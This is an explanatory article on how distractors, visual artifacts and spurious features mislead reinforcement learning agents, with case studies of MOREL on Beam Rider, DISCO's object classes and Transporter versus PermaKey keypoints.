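# How irrelevant objects and motion mislead reinforcement learning agents

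## What an agent sees, and when a feature is irrelevant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent may play a video game, steer a robot arm or drive a simulated car. Many agents learn directly from the pixels of a screen or camera. Others receive objects and motion that a second program has extracted from those pixels, and most of what it extracts can be irrelevant to the task. Goel, Weng and Poupart reported in *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that in the Atari shooting game Beam Rider, a motion detector learned to track decorative light beams and missed the enemies. An agent given such input may learn more slowly, gain nothing from it, or come to depend on irrelevant objects or motion.

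### Observation, state, reward and value

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of the game, and takes an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

"State" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state of the world, which the agent may never see in full, from the agent's internal state, which is whatever the agent has retained from its observations so far. The policy acts on the internal state. If each observation completely reveals the world state, the two are the same and can share one symbol. Observations are often incomplete, though. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, which is one reason Atari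 agents usually receive several frames at once. "State" without a qualifier normally means the state of the world.

Reward measures how well things are going at this instant, and value measures how well they will go from now on. The value of a starting state $s_0$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows that policy to the end:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

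Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Many algorithms also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a state with a low immediate reward can still have a high value if it usually leads to better states. Whether an object is relevant likewise depends on future rewards as well as present ones. For example, an enemy at the top of the screen does not reduce the player's reward now, but it may end the game ten seconds later.

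### Pixels or objects

A feature is any quantity that the learner receives after some computation on the raw observation. An object-level feature describes a supposed object's position, outline, class or velocity. The extractor is the program or network that computes these features from images or video. We call the object "supposed" because the extractor may mark something that is not an object in the game.

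The argument for giving agents objects instead of pixels rests on a comparison with people. By 2018, agents that learned from pixels could outscore humans on most Atari games, but they needed far more play to do so. Goel and colleagues attribute this to people's prior knowledge. A person new to a game recognizes spaceships, monsters and balls at once, and can spend the first few minutes working out what to do about them. A neural network that starts from pixels has to use part of its experience to learn which patterns are worth extracting. An object extractor could do that part of the learning for it. The extractor would also shrink the input from the 33,600 pixels of an Atari screen to fifty numbers for ten objects, each with a type, two coordinates and two velocity components.

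The results so far only partly support this. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 13 Atari games and scored them on a scale where 1 is roughly human play. An agent that learned from pixels reached 0.69. An agent given a list of objects and their screen coordinates reached 0.54, although the list came from the game's memory and so had none of the errors an image-based extractor would make. With the same network, giving each object's position and velocity relative to the player's character raised the score to 1.10. A simpler network gained less from the same change, rising from 0.62 to 0.77. So even an accurate list of objects can be worse than pixels if it comes in an awkward form.

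Learned extractors cause further problems. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a world model (a learned model that predicts future states and rewards, which can then train a policy) that breaks each image into object-like pieces. It reconstructed images about as well as DreamerV3, a leading world model without such pieces, but it worked less well for controlling a simulated robot arm. The arm learned to reach a block but struggled to grasp and lift it. The researchers suspect that the object features are at fault, because the arm's approach alone changed a block's features, starting about ten frames before contact. This explanation is tentative because the policy comparison rests on two runs per setting.

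Other evidence favors object-based methods. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) used simulated robot tasks with several irrelevant objects in view and heavy randomization of colors, shapes and backgrounds. Methods that represent the image as a whole tended to fail in the more complex scenes, while the object-based method coped better. It is therefore reasonable to hope that agents can learn from less data this way, but that depends on the extractor picking out the right things and describing them in a form the learner can use.

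### Three ways to be misleading

A *distractor* is something in the observation that varies but has no effect on present or future reward. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of leaves on roadside trees. A self-driving car needs to track traffic signals and other vehicles, but it doesn't need to know where each leaf is.

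A *visual artifact* is an on-screen effect or display element that the agent does not need to act on. For example, the light beams in Beam Rider are large moving shapes that the player can neither shoot nor crash into.

A *spurious feature* correlates with good actions or reward during training but doesn't cause the reward, so an agent that relies on it fails once the correlation breaks. Absolute screen position can be a spurious feature. In the Atari game Asterix, the player's character collects items such as cauldrons, and a cauldron just to the right requires the same move on every platform. An agent that receives absolute coordinates may learn the move only for the positions where it practiced. Derstroff and colleagues tested their agents on altered versions of the games not seen in training. The score dropped by 30 percent with absolute coordinates and by 4 percent with relative coordinates.

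These categories overlap. The beams in Beam Rider are both a visual artifact and a distractor. A row of icons showing the player's remaining lives is a visual artifact but not a distractor, because the number of lives affects how much reward the agent can still expect. The leaves are real objects in the scene, so they are a distractor but not an artifact. Screen position is often useful information (a ship at the left edge cannot go further left), but an agent can still rely on it in the wrong way. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the training data and on how the agent uses the feature, so it can't be determined from the screen alone.

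### The exogenous block model

Much of the theory of distractors starts from the example of an agent walking in a park. In the version given in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021), the agent has a camera and walks along a path beside a pond. Its position depends on the steps it takes, but the ducks, ripples and changing sunlight that fill most of the image do not. These distractors also change in predictable ways, unlike random camera noise. A duck swimming left in one frame will be a little further left in the next, so an algorithm that searches video for predictable structure finds plenty of it in the ducks.

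Their model, the exogenous block Markov decision process, splits the hidden state of the world in two. The endogenous state $s$ is the part that the agent's actions influence, and the exogenous state $e$ is the part that changes regardless of them. (The original notation for $e$ is $\xi$.) The two parts start out independently of each other, and they evolve separately:

$$T(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\; T(e' \mid e)$$

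The left side is the probability that the world moves from the state $(s, e)$ to $(s', e')$ when the agent takes action $a$. On the right, the action appears only in the first factor. The equation also requires that neither part of the state affect the other. A duck that blocked the path would violate it, because the agent's next position would depend on $e$. The 2022 paper *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* notes that this requirement is stricter than an earlier model of exogenous processes by Dietterich and colleagues.

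The agent sees neither part directly. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, write the image as $I = g(s, e)$, where $g$ is a rendering function that draws both parts into one picture. The agent has no labels showing which pixels came from which part. The "block" in the model's name refers to the assumption that two different hidden states never produce the same observation. This makes the problem solvable in principle, because some function from images back to $s$ must exist, but that function is difficult to learn.

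Suppose the path has 100 positions and the background contains 20 objects, each in one of two conditions. The full hidden state then has $100 \times 2^{20}$ possible values, about 105 million, but the walker only needs to tell apart the 100 positions. Efroni and colleagues wanted an algorithm whose data requirements grow with the smaller number. They proved that when the endogenous part behaves almost deterministically, the amount of data their algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of endogenous states times the number of actions, and the number of exogenous states does not enter the bound.

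*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that the split need not be unique. One could also put the ducks into $s$, since the equation doesn't require every component of $s$ to respond to actions. Researchers therefore look for the smallest $s$ that works.

### Uncontrollable does not mean irrelevant

The transition equation does not include reward, and researchers differ on whether the exogenous state can affect it. Efroni and colleagues describe the exogenous state as having no effect on the agent's task, but formally they let the reward depend on the whole observation, including the ducks. Lee and colleagues define the reward on the whole hidden state. In *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control with visual distractors, the exogenous state cannot influence reward by definition. This has an odd consequence for driving, where the benchmark's description counts all vehicles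 as endogenous, even those the agent does not steer, and only the background scenery as exogenous. It is clearer to use "exogenous" to mean that actions have no influence, and to treat relevance to reward separately.

An invented shooting game shows why. The player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen while enemies cross the top on paths the player cannot change. Firing when an enemy is directly overhead scores a point but does not affect the enemy. Light beams sweep across the background, and a flame flickers at the ship's tail whenever the ship moves.

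| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions influence it** | The ship | The engine-flame animation |
| **Actions do not influence it** | The enemies | The light beams |

*Illustrative: a simplified game, with rules chosen so that each thing falls into exactly one cell.*

In the exogenous block model, the top row is $s$ and the bottom row is $e$. An extractor that kept only $s$ would remove the beams, but it would also remove every enemy and keep the flame. In a real game where shots destroy enemies, the agent's actions influence which enemies remain, so even the smallest valid $s$ has to include them.

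The grid comes from *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022), which illustrates it with a person opening a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant, a bird scared off by the movement is controllable but irrelevant, the weather is uncontrollable but relevant, and a distant plane is neither. Wang, Du and colleagues argue that only the curtain matters for choosing an action, because opening it is the best plan in any weather. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*. They argue that a policy needs everything that affects reward, whether or not the agent controls it. For example, a driver cannot control the weather or steer the surrounding cars, but must still adjust to both.

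The disagreement is narrower than it looks because the curtain argument is conditional. Wang and colleagues allow the agent to ignore an uncontrollable factor only if it evolves entirely on its own and contributes a separate term to the reward, $r = r_x + r_y$, where $r_y$ depends on that factor alone. The expected total of $r_y$ is then the same under every policy, so dropping it cannot change which policy is best. They give wind in sailing and traffic lights in driving as examples of things an agent should not ignore.

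The enemies in the shooting game fail this condition, as we can show with just two columns of the screen. Suppose the reward for firing were a sum $f(\text{ship column}) + g(\text{enemy column})$. The rewards in the two cases where the columns match would then total $f(1) + g(1) + f(2) + g(2)$, and so would the rewards in the two cases where they differ. But in the game the agent earns two points from the matching cases and none from the others, so no such sum exists, and the agent has to watch the enemies. Most games with targets or opponents have rewards of this kind, so Liu and colleagues' rule is the safer default.

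### Grouping states by what follows from them

Another definition of irrelevance is based on reward rather than control. A bisimulation groups states so that, for every action, any two states in the same group give the same immediate reward and have the same probability of leading to each group.

Suppose the shooting game has one enemy, which moves at random between neighboring columns. The ship and the enemy can each be in ten columns, the beams can be in eight positions, and the flame has two forms, which makes 1,600 states. Grouping states that share the same ship column and the same enemy column satisfies both conditions, because neither the beams nor the flame affects the score or where the ship and the enemy go next. The resulting 100 groups preserve the enemy's column and leave out the beams and the flame. The split by control would have kept 20 endogenous states, ten ship columns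 times two flame forms, and left out the enemy.

Many groupings satisfy the definition. Freed and colleagues note that putting every state in its own group satisfies it trivially and discards nothing. The useful grouping is the coarsest one, which merges states as far as the two conditions permit and still supports an optimal policy. When single observations do not reveal the state, Freed and colleagues apply the same definition to histories of observations and actions.

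Bisimulation's dependence on reward is also its weakness, and methods that learn bisimulations from experience share this weakness. If every action in every state gives the same reward, all states meet both conditions and form a single group. Efroni and colleagues point out that an agent in a game with rare rewards may be in this position until it first scores, and that such a grouping cannot help it explore. In the shooting game, an agent that has not yet hit anything has no evidence from reward that the enemies differ from the beams.

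## A motion detector that tracked light beams instead of enemies

An extractor that trains before the agent has scored any points needs a signal other than reward to identify what matters. Goel and colleagues used motion in their method, MOREL (Motion-Oriented REinforcement Learning). The extractor first learns to find whatever moves on the screen, and the agent then starts its own training from what the extractor learned. This helped on many Atari games, but on Beam Rider the extractor tracked light beams instead of enemies.

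In Beam Rider, the player's spaceship flies forward at a constant speed and can only move sideways between fixed positions. The aim is to destroy enemy ships while avoiding their attacks and dodging space debris, according to the *BeamRider* documentation for Gymnasium, a library of test environments for reinforcement learning. The player scores by destroying enemies, so an agent has to know where they are.

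### From two frames to twenty masks

MOREL's extractor is a neural network adapted from SfM-Net, an earlier network that works out the geometry of moving objects from video. Nobody labels the objects for it. The network receives two consecutive frames and learns by trying to rebuild the earlier one from the later one, which it can only do well if it works out what moved and how far. It proceeds as follows:

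1. It compresses the two frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. The network has no route around the embedding, so all its information about moving objects has to fit in there.
2. From the embedding it draws 20 masks. Each mask $M^{(k)}$ gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how confidently that pixel belongs to supposed object $k$. A pixel can belong to several objects, or to none if it is background.
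3. It predicts a translation $t_k$ for each mask, meaning how far the object moved horizontally and vertically, and one translation $c$ for the camera.
4. It combines the masks and translations into an optical flow, a map of how far each pixel moved.
5. It uses the flow to warp the second frame into an estimate of the first.

The flow at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$F_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{20} M_{ij}^{(k)}\, t_k + c$$

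Suppose a pixel belongs to just one object, with a mask value of 0.9. If that object moves four pixels to the right and the camera stays still, the flow at that pixel is 3.6 pixels to the right.

The network rebuilds the first frame by copying each pixel's color from the place in the second frame where the flow points. If a ball moved three pixels to the right, the flow at the ball's old position must point three pixels to the right. If the flow there were zero, the network would copy the background now at that position, and the ball would be missing from the rebuilt frame.

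SfM-Net scored its reconstructions pixel by pixel, so the training signal at each pixel depended only on its immediate neighbors. This gives the network little guidance when an object has moved a long way or has a flat, even color. Goel and colleagues instead used structural dissimilarity (DSSIM), which compares two images through an 11-by-11-pixel window, so more distant pixels contribute to the signal.

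A good reconstruction does not guarantee sensible masks, though. Two masks over the same patch, one moving five pixels right and the other three pixels left, produce the same flow as a single mask moving two pixels right. To discourage such combinations, the researchers added a penalty on each mask multiplied by its translation:

$$L_{\text{seg}} = L_{\text{reconstruct}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \left\lVert M^{(k)} \times t_k \right\rVert_1$$

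The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values over all pixels. In the example, the penalty is four times as large for the pair of masks as for the single mask. If the penalty applied to the masks alone, the network could reduce it to a hundredth without changing the flow, by making its mask values 100 times smaller and its translations 100 times larger. Multiplying the masks by the translations before applying the penalty prevents this.

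If the penalty is too strong, the network predicts no motion, since that makes the penalty zero. The researchers therefore raised $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ gradually from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 of 250,000 training steps. They trained the network on 100,000 frames collected from a player that moved at random, 1 percent of the 10 million frames each agent later trained on.

### From the extractor to the agent

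The agent starts with a copy of the part of the network that produces the embedding. It also gets a second network of the same shape, with random starting weights, because some games contain important fixed objects, such as treasures, keys and bombs, that the motion training would not teach the extractor to record. Another layer combines the 512 numbers from each network, and the agent's policy and value estimate both use the result. The policy therefore uses the embedding from which the extractor produces the masks, but never receives the masks themselves.

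While the agent learns from reward, the extractor keeps training on its own loss, $L_{\text{seg}}$. Goel and colleagues call this joint optimization. One reason for it is that the agent can reach screens that random play doesn't. In Q\*bert, random play never reached the second level, so the extractor's training images contained none of it. The agent eventually reached that level, and joint training greatly improved the agent's performance by letting the extractor adapt to the new screens.

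Beam Rider probably has the same gap. According to the manual for Activision's *Beamrider*, the player must destroy 15 white saucers to leave a sector, and later sectors add new kinds of enemies and debris. A random player is unlikely to have seen many of these objects.

### How the loss can be low while the enemies go missing

On Beam Rider, the network reached a low loss after learning to segment the light beams but not the much smaller enemies. Goel and colleagues call the beams purely visual effects.

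Calling the beams "purely visual" is a little too strong, because they mark where ships and shots can go. Activision's manual describes the ship as dodging from beam to beam, and a torpedo as destroying the first object it meets on a beam. The code for the game in OCAtari, a library that reads objects' positions from an Atari game's memory, likewise relies on enemies coming down fixed lanes once they leave the top of the screen. But the lanes don't move, so an agent needs to learn them only once. Following the beams' animation from frame to frame gives it no information about where the enemies are.

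A simplified example shows how lopsided the training signal can be. OCAtari gives a saucer a default size of 8 by 5 pixels on the original 160-by-210 screen. Shrinking the screen to 84 by 84 leaves the saucer about 4 pixels wide and 2 high, or about 8 pixels. Suppose three saucers cover 24 pixels, and the moving parts of the beams cover 600 of the frame's 7,056 pixels. Suppose also that every moving pixel counts as one error unless the network accounts for its motion.

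| Motion the network accounts for | Errors left | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 624 | 0% |
| Saucers only | 600 | 4% |
| Beams only | 24 | 96% |
| Both | 0 | 100% |

*Illustrative: the saucer size comes from OCAtari, while the beam area and the way of counting errors are invented.*

A network that finds only the beams gets more than 99 percent of the frame right, so its training loss looks good, even though a network that finds only the saucers would be far more useful to the player. Judged by its loss, the saucer network would seem to have barely learned anything.

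This explains why the network would learn the beams first, but not why it stopped there, since finding the enemies too would lower the reconstruction error further. Several parts of the design may have contributed, but this is an inference that Goel and colleagues didn't test.

The detector may have tracked the beams instead of the saucers partly because of its embedding of 512 numbers, which has to record each saucer's position separately but may need only a few numbers for a regular beam animation. The coarseness of the masks may also contribute. The network first produces them as a grid of 21 by 21 cells, then enlarges them. Each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels of the frame, so a saucer fills only half a cell.

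The penalty grows with area, so it doesn't inherently discourage small objects. If an 8-pixel saucer and 600 beam pixels all move two pixels, the penalties are 16 and 1,200, which is the same amount per pixel. A small object is at a disadvantage only if its mask is too loose. For example, if the network fills a whole 4-by-4 cell to cover a saucer, the penalty applies to 16 pixels but the mask corrects only 8.

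The DSSIM window could help or hurt the detection of enemies. A saucer of 4 by 2 pixels overlaps 168 possible positions of the window, so missing it affects much more of the score than its own 8 pixels. But each window contains 121 pixels, and because enemies travel along the beams, many of those windows would also contain part of a beam, which could dominate the comparison. The researchers trained versions of MOREL without DSSIM, without the penalty and without its gradual introduction, and concluded that the method needs all three. They do not report how each change affected the masks on Beam Rider.

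Whichever of these mattered most, $L_{\text{seg}}$ does not depend on reward, so an error on an enemy counts no more than an equally large error on a beam.

### What the mistake cost the agent

Goel and colleagues measured the effect on learning with an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They used A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together, and ran each agent with three random seeds. These were the five agents:

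- a standard A2C agent, the baseline
- an agent with MOREL's two-network architecture but random starting weights
- an agent that started from an autoencoder, a network that had learned to reproduce frames from the same 100,000 images without looking for motion
- an agent with only the transferred motion network and no joint training
- the full MOREL agent, with the second network and joint training.

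Across the games in this study, MOREL needed less play than the baseline to reach a given score. The larger architecture did not help on its own, and starting from the autoencoder helped less than starting from the motion network.

The researchers had not expected MOREL to do well on Beam Rider, because motion in that game is a poor indicator of what matters. They report that the jointly trained agent did no worse than the baseline. They also plotted a learning curve for the agent without joint training but do not comment on its performance on this game.

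The results therefore show that the agent's prior (an assumption built in before it learns from reward) was wasted, though its score did not collapse. The extractor took 100,000 frames and 250,000 steps to train and gave the agent no benefit. An irrelevant input can also slow learning, but three runs per agent are too few to tell whether there was a small slowdown.

It isn't clear how the full agent overcame this problem. The second network could have learned to find enemies from reward, much as the baseline's network does. Reward may also have changed the motion network during joint training. The ablation cannot separate these explanations, because the full agent adds both the second network and joint training. Joint training seems the less likely explanation on this game, since it keeps training the motion network on the same loss that led it to track the beams.

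Goel and colleagues then ran the full method on all 59 Atari games available to them. With A2C, MOREL improved learning on 26 games, made little difference on 30 and made it worse on 3. With PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, it improved learning on 25 games, made little difference on 25 and made it worse on 9. The motion prior helped far more often than it hurt, but with each algorithm it gave no benefit on more than half of the games.

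### A split paddle and merged invaders

As in Beam Rider, the masks in Breakout did not match what a person would call objects. The player in Breakout bounces a ball off a paddle, and the network split that paddle into left and right parts, leaving out the middle. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the paddle's uniform color. If a paddle 12 pixels wide moves two pixels to the right, the ten pixels where its old and new positions overlap look the same in both frames, and only two pixels at each end change. The network can therefore rebuild the frame without assigning any motion to the middle.

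In Space Invaders, many enemies cross the screen in formation, and the network put them all on one mask. This is efficient under the flow equation, because one mask with one translation describes the whole formation's movement. Tracking each invader separately would be more useful to a player, because each shot destroys only one.

These errors are milder than the one on Beam Rider, where the masks contained no information about enemies. Half a paddle at each end still shows where the paddle is, and a mask that outlines the whole formation still contains the invaders' positions. However, these masks don't divide the scene into the objects that the player acts on.

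### Is motion a good guide to what matters?

One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Goel and colleagues' paper asked why anyone should assume that moving objects are important, and whether the masks had to be learned. Atari backgrounds hardly move, so a standard optical flow calculation or background subtraction (removing whatever stays the same between frames) might be enough.

Experiments on tasks built around moving objects provide evidence for the assumption. *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects* (2019) gave agents optical flow as an additional input. This consistently improved the policies they learned, and agents could not learn some of the tasks at all without explicit motion information. But the researchers had chosen tasks where moving objects mattered, so the results show that motion is useful when it is relevant but don't show how often it is. One version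 of the flow network learned from reward alone, which could in principle teach it to favor the motion that matters. This worked on some tasks, but on harder ones the network still had to be trained directly on optical flow first.

There is also some support for the reviewer's suggestion of using plain optical flow. Liu, Zhang and Ballard (2018), in *An Initial Attempt of Combining Visual Selective Attention with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed the flow between two frames with a standard formula that needs no training. They used it to amplify an A2C agent's internal features by up to a factor of two wherever something moved, and left the other features in place. The agent improved moderately on all four games tested: Breakout, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man and Centipede. The study did not compare this method with learned masks, so it does not show whether MOREL's added components are worthwhile.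 Plain flow might pick up Beam Rider's enemies as well as its beams, since it doesn't have to fit them into an embedding, but it would still amplify the beams.

A small experiment by Liu, Zhang and Ballard shows how reward can affect which objects a network represents. They trained a network to catch a falling ball with a paddle and averaged its internal feature maps into a single image. The image showed both the ball and the paddle, but the paddle disappeared when they trained the network with all rewards set to zero. MOREL's extractor trains without reward from the start, so it has no comparable pressure to represent the objects a player needs.

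Later work improved motion-based extractors without removing the assumption. In *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*, Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022) used optical flow to show existing object detectors where objects were likely to be. They also trained the detectors to describe an object consistently from one frame to the next. They measured performance by F-score, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. For one detector, SPACE, the average F-score rose from 38 to 85 percent over eight Atari games, which did not include Beam Rider.

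Delfosse and colleagues also tested whether better detection led to better play. They trained agents to play Pong using exact object positions, then gave them positions from the detectors instead. With exact positions, the agents averaged 20 points, close to the maximum of 21. With the original detector they averaged −21, no better than random play, and with the improved detector −11. This was a clear gain, but most of the gap remained. They acknowledge that their method is biased toward moving objects and suggest learning object features from reward as a next step. In a game like Beam Rider, the bias toward motion would be only part of the difficulty, because the beams and the enemies both move.

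Another NeurIPS reviewer wanted a comparison with attention, in which an agent learns from data which parts of the image to weight more heavily. Attention does not require MOREL's built-in assumption that moving objects are useful, so the comparison would have been especially informative on Beam Rider, where that assumption was wrong. Goel and colleagues name attention as future work and suggest that the game would need a different learned prior.

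### What the masks do not show about the policy

Goel and colleagues present the masks as a way to check whether an agent bases its decisions on sensible information. They published videos of trained agents with the masks drawn over the game. The NeurIPS reviewer who had questioned the focus on motion also objected to this use of the masks, arguing that detecting objects gives no insight into a policy's decisions.

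In Beam Rider, the masks made the extractor's mistake easy to see, and a score alone would not have revealed it. But a person who looked only at the masks might conclude that the agent could not detect enemies, and the scores make that unlikely. The jointly trained agent scored no worse than an ordinary A2C agent, so it probably got information about the enemies elsewhere, most plausibly from the second network, which has no masks to inspect.

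Even a mask that outlines every enemy perfectly would not prove that the policy uses their positions, because the policy could give the motion embedding little weight. To find out what a policy relies on, researchers have to change its input and see whether its actions change. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work that does this by painting over one object at a time with the surrounding background, but the method needed hand-made templates for each object. On Beam Rider, a researcher could erase the beams from the screen, then the enemies, and compare how much each change alters the agent's moves.

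## Extractors that report false, merged or missing objects

MOREL's agent had a second network it could rely on when the motion embedding left out the enemies. In many other systems, the agent receives only a list of objects, so any error in the list directly affects its decisions. The extractor that produces the list can report objects that don't exist or don't matter, merge several objects into one, split one into several, or miss objects, especially small ones.

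The damage depends partly on how the system turns a list of objects, which varies in length, into the fixed set of numbers that most neural networks need. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes one method, in which the designer decides in advance how many objects of each class the agent can receive. During play, the program sorts the detected objects by distance from a key object, such as the player's character, drops any that do not fit and fills empty places with zeros. Suppose the list has room for three enemies, and the real ones are 12, 30 and 45 pixels to the player's right.

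| What the extractor finds | Distances the agent receives |
|---|---|
| All three enemies | 12, 30, 45 |
| All three, plus a life icon 20 pixels away classed as an enemy | 12, 20, 30 |
| The two nearest enemies merged into one | 21, 45, 0 |
| The nearest enemy split into two halves | 11, 13, 30 |
| Only the two farther enemies | 30, 45, 0 |

*Illustrative: the distances are invented.*

The false enemy and the split enemy each push a real enemy off the list. Merging puts an enemy where none exists and hides the one closest to the player. When the extractor misses the nearest enemy, the others each move up a place, so the first distance in the list, normally that of the most urgent threat, jumps from 12 to 30. The zero that fills the last place is ambiguous because it could also mean that an enemy is touching the player.

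### How DISCO builds its list

DISCO (Detecting Instances of Classes of Objects) was an early attempt to extract objects from many games with one program. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) reports tests of it on 55 Atari games. Its designers had noticed that most objects in a game belong to a few classes. Freeway, for example, has ten cars on screen, and an agent that learns to avoid one should be able to avoid them all.

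DISCO prepares for each game by studying sample screens, which come from a human's play followed by random actions. It then works as follows:

1. It counts how often each color appears at each pixel across 18,000 screens and uses the counts to identify a fixed background.
2. It subtracts that background from 36,000 screens and lists the moving patches, or blobs, that remain.
3. It sorts the blobs into classes, up to a maximum of ten.
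4. It discards classes that appear too rarely or only in a small region of the screen.
5. It merges classes with similar shapes.
6. During play, it finds members of these classes on each screen and encodes where they are. It also encodes the relative position and velocity of every pair of objects from different classes.

The encoding in the last step is tile coding. DISCO lays eight overlapping grids over the possible positions, and each grid cell, or tile, becomes a feature that is active when an object falls inside it. The learning algorithm, SARSA(λ), estimates the value of an action by adding up one learned weight for every active feature. When a class has several members on screen, DISCO adds their features together. In the underwater game Seaquest, the positions of the fish relative to the player's submarine therefore contribute

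$$\sum_{i \in \text{fish}} w_a \cdot \phi(x_i - x_{\text{sub}})$$

to the estimated value of action $a$. Here $x_i - x_{\text{sub}}$ is the offset from the submarine to fish $i$, $\phi$ converts that offset into active tiles, and $w_a$ holds the weights for the action. All fish share the same weights, so the agent can apply what it learns from one fish to the rest.

In Seaquest, DISCO correctly put the different fish in one class, but it also put a life icon and the oxygen bar in that class. The fourth step should filter out such display elements because they stay in a small part of the screen. But it removes only whole classes, and a class that contains fish would pass because fish swim across much of the screen.

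The sum above shows how a false fish could do harm. The icon's absolute position is a minor problem, since the icon never moves and the agent can learn a separate weight for its tile. But its position relative to the submarine changes whenever the submarine moves, and can fall in the same tile as a real fish. Suppose a real fish in that tile lowers the score by 10 points on average, the icon has no effect, and each appears there equally often. The best single weight is then −5, so the agent underestimates the danger of real fish and avoids safe water.

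The oxygen bar, however, matters to the player, who has to surface before the air runs out. DISCO classes it as a fish, which adds a false enemy and hides how much air is left.

### Low scores with several possible causes

Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. For each game they ran 30 trials, each with 5,000 training episodes and 500 test episodes. They compared DISCO with simpler methods that do not detect objects. Basic subtracts the background, divides the screen into a 16-by-14 grid and records which colors appear in each cell. Another, BASS, uses fewer colors but adds features for pairs of color-and-cell combinations.

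DISCO did much worse than both BASS and Basic. Over all 55 games, it scored significantly higher than BASS on 5 and significantly lower on 48. It was better than Basic on 13 and worse on 39.

| Game | DISCO | Basic | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders (tuning) | 239 | 204 | 156 |
| Seaquest (tuning) | 422 | 579 | 108 |
| Beam Rider (tuning) | 563 | 929 | 435 |
| Battlezone (unseen) | 0 | 15,534 | 2,920 |
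| River Raid (unseen) | 0 | 1,709 | 1,609 |
| Time Pilot (unseen) | 0 | 1,728 | 3,459 |

*Average scores from Bellemare and colleagues, rounded.*

On Beam Rider, DISCO did better than random play but far worse than Basic. However, that game is a weak test of object detection for these agents, because a policy that always took the same action scored 996, more than any of the five learning methods in the study.

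DISCO also did much worse on games that the researchers had not used for tuning. It beat random play on all five tuning games and beat Basic on two. On the 50 unseen games, its average fell below random play's on 18, compared with 8 for Basic. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that DISCO is less robust than their other methods.

False objects such as the life icon may have contributed, but the study does not measure their effect. The assumption of a fixed background is another likely cause, because it does not hold in River Raid or Battlezone. River Raid's scenery scrolls, and Battlezone shows the world from inside a tank, so turning moves almost the whole image.

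But Basic and BASS subtract the background in the same way, and both scored above 12,000 on Battlezone. Their color grids still record something useful when scenery remains in the image. A failed subtraction probably harms DISCO more because DISCO must then divide the image into separate objects and find a few stable classes among them.

DISCO keeps only moving blobs, so it can miss stationary objects that matter. Its filter can also discard a rare but important enemy. Its thresholds were tuned on five games and may not have suited the others.

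DISCO averaged exactly zero on seven games, including River Raid, where random play scores 1,609. An agent with somewhat faulty features should still score by accident over 15,000 test episodes, so a few misclassified icons probably don't explain the zeros. It seems more likely that the agent received almost no usable features or learned a policy that avoided scoring altogether. Bellemare and colleagues do not explain these results.

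### Keypoints that follow moving strips

Later extractors learned to find objects instead of following hand-written steps, but moving distractors could still mislead them. Some produce keypoints, a fixed number of marked locations, each with a description of the image around it. *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019) introduced one such method, Transporter, which learns by using keypoints to reconstruct one video frame from another. Keypoints help most where the two frames differ, so Transporter, like MOREL, favors things that move.

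*Unsupervised Object Keypoint Learning using Local Spatial Predictability* (Gopalakrishnan, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) proposed PermaKey, an alternative that locates places that are hard to predict from their surroundings. One network learns a set of image features. A second predicts the features of each small patch from the eight patches around it, which works well for plain background but poorly for a character standing in front of it. A third network then places keypoints where they best account for the map of prediction errors.

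Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared Transporter and PermaKey by adding colored strips at random places on the screen, which created an illusion of motion. Transporter placed many of its keypoints on the strips, but PermaKey placed few there because the pattern appeared so often in its training images that it became predictable. When the number of keypoints is fixed, each one on a strip leaves one fewer for the objects in the game, so this kind of false object also causes missed ones.

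| Game and method | Normal score | Score with strips |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, Transporter | 455 | 357 |
| Seaquest, PermaKey | 520 | 562 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Transporter | 983 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PermaKey | 1,039 | 575 |

*Each score is an average over three trained policies. Transporter's scores come from the reimplementation by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues.*

On Seaquest, the strips hurt only the agent that used Transporter. On Ms. Pac-Man, both agents lost about half their score, so misplaced keypoints cannot fully explain the drop. The researchers suggest that the strips covered the fruit the player collects. Results varied widely between the three policies, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

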